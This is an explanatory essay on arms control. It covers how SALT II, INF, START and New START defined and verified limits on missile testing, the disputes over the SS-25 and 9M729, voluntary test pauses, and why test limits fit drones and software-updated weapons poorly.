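The text of SALT II, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines a "new" missile by comparison with those that either country had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent, if it had a different number of stages, or if any stage switched between liquid and solid fuel. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads,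 the bus that releases them and any decoys.

Suppose a country had tested the invented missile in the first column before the deadline:

| Measurement | Original | 4 per cent larger | 6 per cent larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | 20.8 m | 21.2 m |
| Largest diameter | 2 m | 2.08 m | 2.12 m |
| Launch weight | 40 tonnes | 41.6 tonnes | 42.4 tonnes |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,040 kg | 1,060 kg |
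| Status | Existing type | Modified existing type | New type |

The country could test and deploy the 4 per cent version freely. The 6 per cent version would use up the country's one exception, or break the treaty if the exception had already been used. A 6 per cent increase or decrease in throw-weight alone would have the same result, unless the decrease came from carrying fewer warheads or decoys.

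The country could not get round the rule by enlarging the missile in two steps, because the treaty always compared a missile with those of 1979 rather than with its latest version. Adding another 4 per cent to the 1,040 kg version would bring the throw-weight to about 1,082 kg, which is 8.2 per cent above the original.

The limits on the one permitted new missile were looser at first. Its stages and fuel type had to match those of the first missile launched, but engineers could change its size and weight during early tests. The 5 per cent tolerance applied only after the 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

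### Counting warheads by tests

SALT II counted every launcher for a type of missile tested with MIRVs as a MIRV launcher, even if its own missile carried a single warhead. The treaty also barred both countries from testing or deploying an existing type of intercontinental missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in a test. The limit was ten for the Soviet SS-18, the largest missile in either arsenal, and seven for the American Minuteman III.

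The negotiators anticipated several ways around this cap. A country could rehearse releasing extra warheads by having the missile's bus make the release manoeuvres without releasing anything, so the treaty counted those manoeuvres as releases. A country could also fit more warheads on a missile by making each one smaller, so the treaty barred existing types of multiple-warhead missile from carrying warheads lighter than the lightest already tested on that type.

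A missile's test record could overstate the number of warheads it carried when deployed. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three, and it promised in SALT II not to exceed three in future.

START I, the 1991 treaty that replaced SALT II, used flight tests to count warheads as well as to cap them. A new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in any flight test. If a country tested a missile with eight warheads and deployed it with three, each deployed missile counted as carrying eight. This gave both countries a reason not to test with more warheads than they planned to deploy. For some new types, including those with one warhead, START I also set a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight, which made it harder to pass off a large missile as a single-warhead one.

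### Telemetry and encryption

Foreign radars and satellites can track a missile's path, but they reveal much less about its weight. The best source for that is telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Engineers need this data because they usually can't recover the missile. Another country can intercept the same signals with antennas on land, ships or aircraft.

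Acceleration data is especially useful because a rocket's mass equals its thrust divided by the acceleration it produces. If a stage pushes with 60,000 newtons and accelerates at 30 metres per second squared, the stage and everything it carries have a mass of 2,000 kg. An analyst who can also estimate the mass of the stage and its remaining fuel can subtract that to get the throw-weight. Encryption hides these readings and makes a 5 per cent tolerance very hard to check.

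SALT II allowed each country to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification of the treaty. But a government that objected to encryption had to explain which missing data it needed, which might reveal what it could intercept. An American who took part in the talks called the clause a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. According to *SALT SHAKERS*, an American article from the 1980s, both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities. The article reports that the Soviet Union encrypted significantly more of its telemetry after 1981. The Reagan administration complained, but the wording allowed the Soviet Union to argue that the encrypted data was unrelated to the treaty.

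The treaty had a clearer rule against hiding which launcher a missile used in a test. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule too, in a report that the Los Angeles Times covered in *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. President Reagan said such concealment could also make it harder to assess the key features of any future missile.

### The SS-25: new missile or old?

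The most important dispute over the new-type rule concerned the SS-25, a Soviet single-warhead missile. The Soviet Union had named the SS-X-24 as its one new type, so American officials called the SS-25 a second new type and therefore a violation. In October 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, said the SS-25 was operational, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*.

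Moscow replied that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile it had first deployed in the late 1960s. The Soviet news agency Tass insisted that the work was "in strict accordance" with the treaty and that no second new missile existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, according to *TWO STICKING POINTS OF SALT*, another American article from the period. If the SS-13 could lift 1,000 kg, for example, the treaty would have allowed a modified version to lift up to 1,050 kg, but the SS-25 could lift 1,500 kg by this estimate.

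The United States also complained about the ratio of the SS-25's warhead weight to its throw-weight. SALT II required the single warhead on certain existing types to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a country could not test a missile with one small warhead while leaving room for more. Moscow's claim that the SS-25 was a modified SS-13 created a problem for it, because the ratio rule could then apply to the missile.

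But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that American intelligence agencies acknowledged their data on the old SS-13 were spotty. The American case was still probably right. If the estimate for the SS-25 was accurate, that missile was legal only if the United States had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight by about 30 per cent. That would be a large error, though a possible one for a missile that the Soviet Union had tested in the 1960s.

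The negotiators could have prevented much of this argument by recording the weight and dimensions of every existing missile. The data the two governments exchanged under SALT II gave only the numbers of launchers, bombers and certain air-launched missiles. A percentage limit is much easier to enforce if both sides have agreed on the starting figures.

Better data would not necessarily have stopped the Soviet Union from deploying the SS-25. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said the deployment had "been expected for a long time". The United States knew about the missile before it entered service but couldn't persuade the Soviet Union to give it up.

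### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided arguments about whether a missile counted as new by banning a whole class of missiles. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could possess, produce or flight-test ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft.

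According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, the INF Treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. The stricter rule for cruise missiles made sense because engineers can easily test one with a partly filled tank or bring it down early. But the rule meant that observers had to estimate how far the missile could have flown.

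The treaty also made an exception for naval and air-launched cruise missiles. A country could launch one from a fixed stand on the ground at a test site if it did not intend to base that missile on land. The stand had to be used only for tests and look different from the launchers for ground-based cruise missiles. Other countries could photograph the stand but could not verify what its owner intended to do with the missile.

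The United States believes that Russia used this exception to develop the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. In late 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*).

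Neither series looked illegal by itself. The long flights could have been tests of a naval missile, and the short ones tests of a ground-launched missile below the treaty's range limit. But together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Observers could detect the violation only if they recognised that both series involved the same missile. Coats said it closely resembled other cruise missiles the same design bureau was developing.

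Coats said that testing began in the late 2000s and ended by 2015, and that Russia had fielded several battalions by late 2018. The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, the United States accused Russia in a later compliance report of trying to "covertly exploit" the exception.

Russia denied all this. At a briefing in January 2019, Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky said that the 9M729 had a range of 480 kilometres, 10 less than the older 9M728, because it had a heavier warhead. He said that troops could not add fuel because the factory fuelled the missile and sealed it in its container. He also said that every surface-to-surface missile launched from the Kapustin Yar range between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within INF limits, apart from strategic missiles that Russia had announced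 in advance (TASS's *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*).

The Diplomat (2019) pointed out that the briefing did not directly rebut Coats's account of the two test series. The briefing also left unclear whether Matveyevsky's total included naval missiles launched from land. Coats said Russia acknowledged the missile's existence only after the United States published its name, which makes Russia's denial less convincing. However, the United States has not published the tracking data that could settle the matter.

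The treaty would have been easier to verify with a simpler test rule that banned every cruise missile flight of more than 500 kilometres from a land-based launcher, fixed or mobile, because nobody would have had to prove what the missile was for. Navies would have had to carry out their longer tests at sea, which would have been more expensive but probably manageable.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. That same month, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched version of the Navy's Tomahawk with a range the treaty had banned. The treaty had kept such missiles off American land launchers, but its exemption for naval missiles had preserved most of the technology.

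### START I's data exchange and New START's smaller one

START I required both countries to share telemetry from flight tests of long-range missiles. The testing country had to broadcast the data during the flight, without encryption except in limited cases, and then give the other country a recording and the information needed to interpret it. This meant that neither government had to reveal what its own antennas could collect or prove that it needed a particular reading.

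New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, required the two countries to share much less telemetry. They would exchange data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. The country conducting the tests chose which launches to share, so it could withhold data from its most interesting tests.

New START's negotiators could accept less telemetry because the treaty did not limit throw-weight or base a missile's warhead count on its flight tests. It counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could visit bases to check. This was more accurate than START I's method, since a missile that had been tested with eight warheads but carried three now counted as three. But it depended on access to Russian and American bases, which either government could stop.

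New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia then halted the required data exchanges. Both countries said they still observed the numerical limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

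### After New START

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia lost the numerical caps and the legal basis for resuming inspections and telemetry exchanges. They also lost the treaty's rules against interfering with, or concealing weapons from, each other's satellites and other national technical means. A separate 1988 agreement on announcing long-range missile launches did not expire with the treaty. The other country learns from an announcement when to watch, but not what the missile weighs or how well it performs.

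The immediate loss of information was smaller than the legal change, because Russia had already ended most cooperation. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that "we did lose something" and that the treaty had provided a foundation. Restarting inspections under existing rules would have been much easier than negotiating new ones.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. Putin offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks as soon as possible. It dismissed the idea of an informal six-month extension, which Axios had reported, saying any extension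 would have to be formal.

Six months later, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place. At the Shenzhen summit in November, the United States, Russia and China pledged only to discuss nuclear risks. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China maintains that the other two must substantially reduce their arsenals before it accepts limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported the planned dialogue in December, but risk reduction can mean crisis hotlines rather than limits on missiles.

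### Whether the limits slowed new missiles

These treaties mostly steered missile development towards what they still allowed. SALT II was meant to limit each country to one new type of intercontinental missile, but the Soviet Union developed the SS-24 as its new type and the SS-25 as a supposed modification of an existing one. The rule did not cover submarine-launched missiles, so each country could introduce any number of new types within limits on their size and a cap of 14 warheads per missile.

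SALT II probably restricted warhead numbers more than missile technology. It capped the warheads on each existing type of missile at the number already flight-tested on it. Without those caps, the Soviet Union could have tried to fit more, smaller warheads on the SS-18. The Soviet Union also promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, which it had already flight-tested. These limits were useful, but they didn't stop engineers from improving accuracy, because the treaty's definition of a new missile didn't include it.

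The case that the INF Treaty caused delay is stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and according to the United States, Russia did not begin developing the 9M729 until the mid-2000s. Its test programme then lasted until 2015. Normal engineering took some of that time, and secrecy may have added more. But Russia's economic troubles after the Cold War and the naval missiles that the treaty let it keep partly explain the long gap before development began.

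Faster design would weaken a tolerance like SALT II's. The treaty's fixed comparison date is a good safeguard against gradual growth. If the treaty had compared each version only with the previous one, ten increases of 4 per cent would have raised a missile's throw-weight by 48 per cent, close to the difference that the United States alleged between the SS-13 and the SS-25. Ten redesigns would take 50 years at one every five years, but only about four years at one every five months, the time Sandia gives for developing Aires Tide.

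Even with a fixed date, engineers could make many rapid changes within the permitted 5 per cent. They could give an AI design tool the treaty's measurements as constraints and ask it to improve everything else, such as the guidance, materials or shape of the re-entry vehicle. Each version might fly only once or twice before the next replaced it. Foreign analysts would have to judge differences of a few per cent from very little data, possibly with the telemetry encrypted. A yearly cap on flights would be harder to evade this way, because observers can count launches without measuring the missiles.

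## Test pauses without a treaty: ballistic missiles, hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons

In 1977 President Carter proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each test no more than six long-range missiles a year, but the Soviet Union rejected the idea. Later proposals would have stopped such tests altogether, and some would have begun with a pause that governments could declare without waiting for a treaty. North Korea paused tests of its longest-range missiles from late 2017 until early 2022. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and dozens of other countries made the same pledge. No country paused tests of hypersonic missiles, which Russia and China have deployed.

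### The proposal to ban missile flights

The Federation of American Scientists wanted to eliminate all ballistic missiles. Its *Revisiting Zero Ballistic Missiles* (1992) set out a draft treaty under which the United States and Russia would destroy half of theirs, then the rest once the countries that threatened them did the same. The nuclear powers could keep their bombers, so a rival with a few hidden missiles could not easily disarm them.

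In a chapter of *Space Power Interests*, edited by Hayes (1996), FAS analyst Lora Lumpe examined a smaller step, a ban on flight tests. She argued that it would stop new long-range missiles and gradually reduce confidence in old ones, much as Potter had hoped to do with MIRVs. She thought the ban would be easier to verify than any other arms control agreement because early-warning satellites could detect the flights.

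Lumpe believed that engineers needed flight tests because missiles fail in ways nobody predicts. In the winter of 1965–66, a Soviet missile of a type already produced in the thousands exploded on its launch pad during a routine test. Engineers had tested its engine every 10 degrees from 40 °C to −40 °C but had skipped −30 °C, and the fault appeared only around that temperature. Six of the eight new strategic missiles that the two superpowers first flew in the 1980s failed on their first flight.

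The American armed forces typically flew a new design 20 to 30 times during development, and another 30 to 40 times before they trusted their estimates of its reliability. Lumpe noted that engineers needed fewer flights as simulations, instruments and ground tests improved. AI will probably reduce the number further, which would make a ban less restrictive. But a simulation would have caught the Soviet fault only if the people who built the simulation had understood the cause, and hundreds of scientists had failed to reproduce similar faults in the laboratory.

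A ban would also have done little to limit the simple, short-range Scud missiles that many developing countries had bought from the Soviet Union, because buyers could deploy them with little or no testing.

Janne Nolan, an expert on missile proliferation, doubted that developing countries would give up missiles just because the great powers stopped testing theirs. Walter Slocombe, an American defence expert, warned that governments would worry about undetected faults in their missiles and eventually abandon the ban. Lumpe replied that the armed forces already flew too few old missiles to notice a gradual decline, and relied mainly on inspections and ground tests. The United States was then launching 20 to 30 long-range missiles a year. Lumpe's reply is a good one for missiles with a long flight record, but it would not have reassured a government that wanted new ones.

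Governments showed little interest in these plans. In *Beyond Missile Defense*, Lichterman, Mian and colleagues (2002) thought this was partly because the plans asked for too much at once. They suggested an immediate pause in missile development, testing and deployment while governments negotiated the rest.

### Telling missiles from space rockets

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can do much of the work of a long-range missile, so a country could test missile parts on satellite launches. Lumpe recommended that every country broadcast its telemetry without encryption, and she set out rules that the arms control analyst Robert Sherman had proposed for each part of a flight:

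| Part of the flight | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Launch | No flights of rocket stages used in deployed missiles, except existing stages that inspectors have tagged for space launches |
| Release of the payload | No release of objects that match a known warhead's weight and change of speed |
| Re-entry | No high-speed re-entry, and no steering near the target |
| Guidance | Inspectors look inside both missiles and space rockets |

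Sherman's re-entry rule probably matters most, because a warhead has to survive the fall through the atmosphere, and launching a satellite into orbit doesn't test that. North Korea launched five large satellite rockets between 2006 and 2016, but 38 North's *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* concluded in 2019 that its engineers still had no measurements of the heat and stress on a warhead re-entering at intercontinental speed, more than 7 km per second. Space companies now bring capsules back from orbit at similar speeds, so negotiators would find it harder than Sherman did to distinguish civilian flights from missile tests.

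A pause on missile tests can collapse quickly if it doesn't specify whether it covers satellite launches. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to stop long-range missile launches in return for American food aid. Six weeks later it launched a rocket carrying a satellite. North Korea maintained that the agreement didn't cover satellites, the United States disagreed, and the deal collapsed.

### North Korea's pause

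In *Why Freezing North Korea's Weapons Programs Would Make Us Safer*, Wright (March 2017) argued that a freeze on tests would keep North Korea from developing a missile that could hit the United States. North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, less than four months later. It flew it again that July and flew the more capable Hwasong-15 in November, then stopped testing intercontinental missiles.

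In April 2018, shortly before summits with South Korea and the United States, North Korea announced that it would end nuclear and intercontinental missile tests and close its nuclear test site (The Korea Times, 2018). Its leader, Kim Jong Un, said that the country had proven its weapons and no longer needed to test them, according to CGTN's *Kim Jong Un says DPRK to suspend nuclear and missile tests*. He included mid-range missiles in that remark, but the formal decision did not cover them.

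Kim's claim was doubtful. 38 North studied early American and Soviet long-range missiles and found that, on average, they failed more often than they succeeded in their first ten flights. Their reliability began to improve consistently only after about 16 flights. North Korea had flown three intercontinental missiles, all on very steep paths, which stress a missile differently than a real attack would.

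38 North assumed that each missile had a 40 per cent chance of working. Ignoring missile defences, North Korea would then have had to fire three for a 78 per cent chance that at least one reached its target (1 − 0.6³). More than a dozen further test flights of each type might have raised reliability to 80 per cent, and two missiles would then have given a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²). Both figures hold only if missiles fail independently, and a shared design fault could have stopped them all. By this estimate, the pause kept North Korea's missiles unreliable, but any American president would still have had to take them seriously.

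North Korea remained free to do nearly everything else. It tested a short-range missile in May 2019 and a submarine-launched one that October, and ran rocket engines on the ground in December. International inspectors, working largely from satellite images, reported signs that it was still producing material for nuclear weapons. President Trump seemed content with this arrangement, telling state governors in February 2019, "As long as there's no testing, we're happy."

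At the end of 2019, with the talks stalled, Kim announced that he no longer felt bound by the pause. In October 2020 he paraded a missile larger than any his country had flown. The United States assessed that North Korea tested parts of it in flight in February and March 2022, though North Korea said those launches were work on a satellite. Another missile exploded soon after take-off in mid-March. On 24 March North Korea flew an intercontinental missile to full altitude and said it was the new Hwasong-17, but South Korea's military thought it was probably the older Hwasong-15.

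| Missile | First known flight | Main advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-14 | July 2017 | North Korea's first intercontinental missile |
| Hwasong-15 | November 2017 | Longer range and a heavier payload |
| Hwasong-17 | 2022 | Larger, and possibly able to carry several warheads |
| Hwasong-18 | April 2023 | Solid fuel, so crews need less time to prepare a launch |
| Hwasong-19 | October 2024 | A larger solid-fuel missile |

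North Korea flew three new types within three years of resuming tests, which suggests that its engineers had kept designing and building throughout the pause. But they went more than four years without data from an intercontinental flight. The pause may not explain the whole gap, because North Korea also closed its borders during the COVID-19 pandemic and needed time to build the new missiles. After it resumed testing, every intercontinental missile it flew through 2024 took a steep path, so the doubts about re-entry remained.

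An earlier North Korean pause on missile flights lasted longer, from September 1999 to July 2006. Wright notes that North Korea announced in March 2005, 16 months before it resumed testing, that it was no longer bound by the pause. North Korea renounced the later pause about 26 months before it resumed long-range flights. Both announcements gave other governments more than a year's warning, though North Korea had no obligation to provide any.

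North Korea's 2018 pause on nuclear tests has outlasted its pause on missile tests. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) noted that the country had not tested a nuclear device since 2017, although it had no formal moratorium and remained ready to test. The 2018 promise therefore can't be the only reason it hasn't tested. It may have enough data for its present warheads, or it may fear the reaction from China, its main trading partner.

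### The hypersonic test ban that nobody tried

Hypersonic speed usually means more than five times the speed of sound, or Mach 5. Long-range ballistic missiles also fly this fast, but "hypersonic missile" normally refers to a weapon that can manoeuvre and flies at this speed for a long distance inside the atmosphere. The two main kinds are glide vehicles, which are launched by a rocket and then fly unpowered for up to thousands of miles, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which use an engine and usually have a shorter range.

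*Just say no* (Gubrud, 2015) proposed a ban on testing both. No country had yet deployed either, and the test record was poor. American long-range gliders had failed in 2010 and 2011. A slower American glider apparently succeeded in November 2011, but its next test, in August 2014, ended in an explosion over the launch pad. China had tested a glider four times, with one spectacular failure. Gubrud concluded from this record that the weapons were possible, but that nobody could make them reliable without tests.

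A hypersonic missile has to withstand extreme heat, stress and corrosion for much longer than a warhead falling from space. Engineers can study some of these conditions in wind tunnels, but Gubrud argued that to confirm the weapon works, they have to fly the complete missile in the open air, where other countries can watch. He suggested that one country suspend its own tests and invite the others to follow. He saw little risk in this, because nobody could secretly perfect and mass-produce the missiles before rivals caught up.

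Kubiak (2019), in *Missile control*, also favoured a ban. She thought satellites, radars and the nuclear test ban's infrasound sensors, which pick up very low-frequency sound, could detect glider tests by their speed, heat and flight path. But long-range hypersonic cruise missiles might require a much denser network of sensors. These missiles start with a small rocket and fly relatively low, so Gubrud's claim that tests are easy to see is weaker for them.

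A more serious objection was that countries would not agree to a ban until they had solved the main technical problems. By then they would have the weapon, and a ban would mainly restrain newcomers, as it would have done with MIRVs. Kubiak acknowledged this scepticism and suggested a ban on deployment if a test ban proved impossible. In June 2019 she cited experts who expected the first usable weapons in 10 to 20 years, but in December of that year Russia announced that its Avangard glider was in service.

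| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | China parades the DF-17, a missile that carries a glider |
| December 2019 | Russia announces that Avangard is in service |
| September 2021 | North Korea reports its first test of a glider |
| January 2023 | Russia sends a frigate to sea with Tsirkon hypersonic cruise missiles |
| June and December 2024 | The United States flies its joint army and navy glider successfully |
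| January 2026 | North Korea fires hypersonic missiles in a drill |

Gubrud was right that developers would need tests. The US Army planned to field its glider in 2023 but missed that date, largely because of failed and cancelled test launches. A test ban would therefore probably have slowed at least the American programme considerably.

Gubrud had argued that a treaty could distinguish missiles from space planes by size, but tests were not always as easy to interpret as he had hoped. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had sent a glider around the world on a rocket that summer. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Governments can dispute the purpose of a launch even when they agree that it took place.

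North Korea tested such weapons repeatedly in 2026. In January it fired a type of missile that had first flown only the previous October, and state media claimed that the missiles hit targets 1,000 km away, according to Free Malaysia Today's *North Korea links missile launch to ‘recent geopolitical crisis’* (2026). ABC News' *North Korea touts new weapons system described as hypersonic* (2026) covered further tests in September.

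In early October North Korea launched another "hypersonic" ballistic missile. *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) described it as apparently the country's most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20, an intercontinental missile revealed in 2025. *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum* (Zwirko, 2026) reported that Kim then opened the museum and promised to keep developing the arms on display. North Korea's claims about how well these missiles manoeuvre are hard to check. But if a test ban began now, North Korea would have to be persuaded to stop in the middle of a programme, while Russia and China could keep the missiles they already have.

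### The pledge not to destroy satellites

Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles launched from Earth. The American, Chinese, Indian and Russian weapons that did this are known as direct-ascent weapons, because they fly straight to the target without entering orbit. Each of the four tests this century destroyed one of the testing country's own satellites:

| Country | Date | Approximate altitude | Tracked pieces of debris |
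|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 |
| United States | February 2008 | 250 km | Fewer than 200 |
| India | March 2019 | 280 km | More than 100 |
| Russia | November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

The altitude matters because thin air slows debris in low orbits until it falls and burns up, usually within months or a few years. Debris from the higher Chinese test can stay in orbit for decades. *The case for a kinetic anti-satellite test ban*, published in The Space Review, therefore proposed that the United States and China ban only high-altitude tests, though it acknowledged that critics might find this too narrow.

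On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The pledge covers every altitude, but it isn't a treaty, and a later president could withdraw it. Canada and New Zealand made the same commitment within months. Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France followed. By late 2023, 37 countries had joined, including every member of the European Union.

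In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make this commitment. Of the four countries that had successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon, the United States voted for the resolution, Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution is not legally binding.

No destructive anti-satellite test is publicly known to have taken place between November 2021 and mid-2025. This is consistent with a growing taboo, but it is weak evidence that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because these tests were already rare. More than a decade passed between the American test in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019.

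The pledge also allows a country to design, build and deploy anti-satellite missiles, and to fire them past a satellite or at an empty point in space. The country can develop lasers, jammers and satellites that attack other satellites, and the pledge does not forbid destroying a satellite in war. The United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, a far greater danger to satellites than another missile test.

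American engineers can also keep learning from missile defence tests. The interceptor that destroyed the satellite in 2008 was a modified SM-3, a missile the navy built to shoot down other missiles. The navy can still test newer versions against missiles in flight, and the debris from these tests soon falls back to Earth.

### Why governments accepted one pause and not the other

Debris gave governments a common reason to support the anti-satellite pledge, because it can hit any country's satellites, including those of the country that created it. After Russia's 2021 test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, had to take shelter. A hypersonic missile that fails over an ocean or a desert causes no comparable harm to other countries.

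Countries also gave up little by making the pledge. Of the 37 that made it, 36 had never destroyed a satellite, and the United States had already shown that it could. In 2015, by contrast, the countries developing hypersonic missiles still needed flight tests to make them work. Russia had another reason to keep testing, because it wanted Avangard to get past American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since the ABM Treaty ended.

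This explanation doesn't account for why Russia and China did not join. Both also depend on satellites and had already tested anti-satellite weapons successfully, so they would probably have lost little technically by joining. They objected that the pledge left countries free to develop and use anti-satellite weapons, and they preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space. The United States objected that their draft lacked verification and would not stop countries from building anti-satellite missiles on the ground. Countries may accept a pause more easily when testing harms them all and they lose little by stopping, but they can still disagree about which weapons to limit.

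The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits the explanation better because, like the anti-satellite pledge, it ruled out the most harmful tests but let governments keep developing the weapons. North Korea's pause restricted weapons development more, because its engineers had no good substitute for long-range flights, but it depended on one leader's decision, which he reversed.

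## Drones, software and biological weapons: development without a visible test

Test limits suit weapons that need a few large, conspicuous trials. But engineers can test a small drone in a field, a cyber tool on a private network and much of a biological weapon indoors, and foreign governments may not notice the tests or recognise what they are. AI may also save the most time on these harder-to-observe weapons. When tests are quick and cheap, design takes up more of the schedule, so faster design shortens the whole project more.

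### Changing a weapon by software

A small attack drone is a light airframe with a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and a computer. The pilot usually steers it by watching its video, and an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the radio. New software might let the drone recognise a vehicle and steer itself over the last part of the flight. Soldiers could load that software onto drones they already have. The drones would look the same and carry the same charge, but they could finish an attack without a pilot.

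Armies already use weapons of this kind. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it. They add that some such drones can switch between waiting for a human's approval and attacking on the AI's decision. Someone watching the flight could not tell which mode the drone was in.

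Engineers still have to check an update before they trust it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI models often fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. But the checks can be modest. A team can run recorded video through the new software, then fly a few drones at an old truck, which looks like ordinary training from a distance.

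Inspectors would have nearly as much difficulty. Under the INF Treaty, they used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that verification rests on physical measurement. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do. Researchers are developing ways to examine models' internals, but experts don't yet accept the results as conclusive.

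Larger uncrewed weapons are a partial exception. The American Valkyrie, a stealthy drone meant to accompany crewed fighters, and the Orca, a long-range submarine drone, are new vehicles that their makers need to test in the open. A test limit might slow the next vehicle of this size, but it would do little to slow later software changes.

### Revision in combat

The war in Ukraine shows how short the cycle of design, use and redesign has become. In April 2026 David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said that Ukraine's uncrewed systems received software updates in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks, according to Dagens' *Ukraine’s drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard*. The month before, a Ukrainian drone commander said in Realtid's *Drönare stöper om västerländska arméer* ("Drones are reshaping Western armies") that front-line technology changes radically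 every six months. The two figures are compatible, since many small updates can add up to a large change, but neither is a measured average.

Military drones soon become ineffective if they aren't updated. Realtid reported an account by Artem Belenkov, chief of staff of Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, of a 2024 delivery of drones that had been effective in 2023. His unit flew them about 50 times, and none got past the front line. He blamed the electronic warfare there, which few European or American drones can withstand.

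Some units have brought designers to the front. Ukraine's 475th Assault Regiment has uniformed programmers, electronics engineers and mechanics who work beside its drone operators. Revue Conflits' *CODE 9.2, Ukraine's laboratory of contemporary warfare*, published in August 2026, contrasts this with the usual procedure, in which a complaint passes up through the command and the procurement offices to a manufacturer, and the repaired equipment arrives months or years later. The regiment's engineers can change a design after a failed attack without going through any of those steps.

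Defences change just as quickly. In early summer 2026 between 40 and 50 per cent of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones were getting through. By December Ukraine's General Staff claimed to stop 77.4 per cent of them, which would mean about 23 per cent were getting through, according to Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. A government at war has reason to make its defences look effective, but the pattern matches the commanders' accounts. Ukraine's military expects to need even faster innovation in 2027, including more AI, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

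A test ban would do almost nothing to slow drone development during a war, because combat flights provide test data. President Carter proposed capping long-range missile tests at six a year, whereas Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping almost 1,600 Shahed-type attack drones in a single week. Each flight gave Russian engineers some information about what fails, and Ukraine's engineers learn from their own attacks in the same way. A state at war won't stop attacking to comply with a test ban, and in peacetime a limit on small drone flights would also restrict farmers, film crews and hobbyists.

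Countries at peace can improve their weapons too, using combat experience from other countries' wars. A British battalion that trained Ukrainian soldiers also learned from them, and now has 78 certified drone pilots among its 300 soldiers and a workshop where they print drone parts.

### What limits on use could do

The alternative is to limit fielding or use. A cap on the number of small drones in service looks unworkable because a foreign government could hardly count them. Ukrainian brigades, for example, buy theirs directly from manufacturers through an online marketplace. A ban on fielding drones with certain software would be no easier to check.

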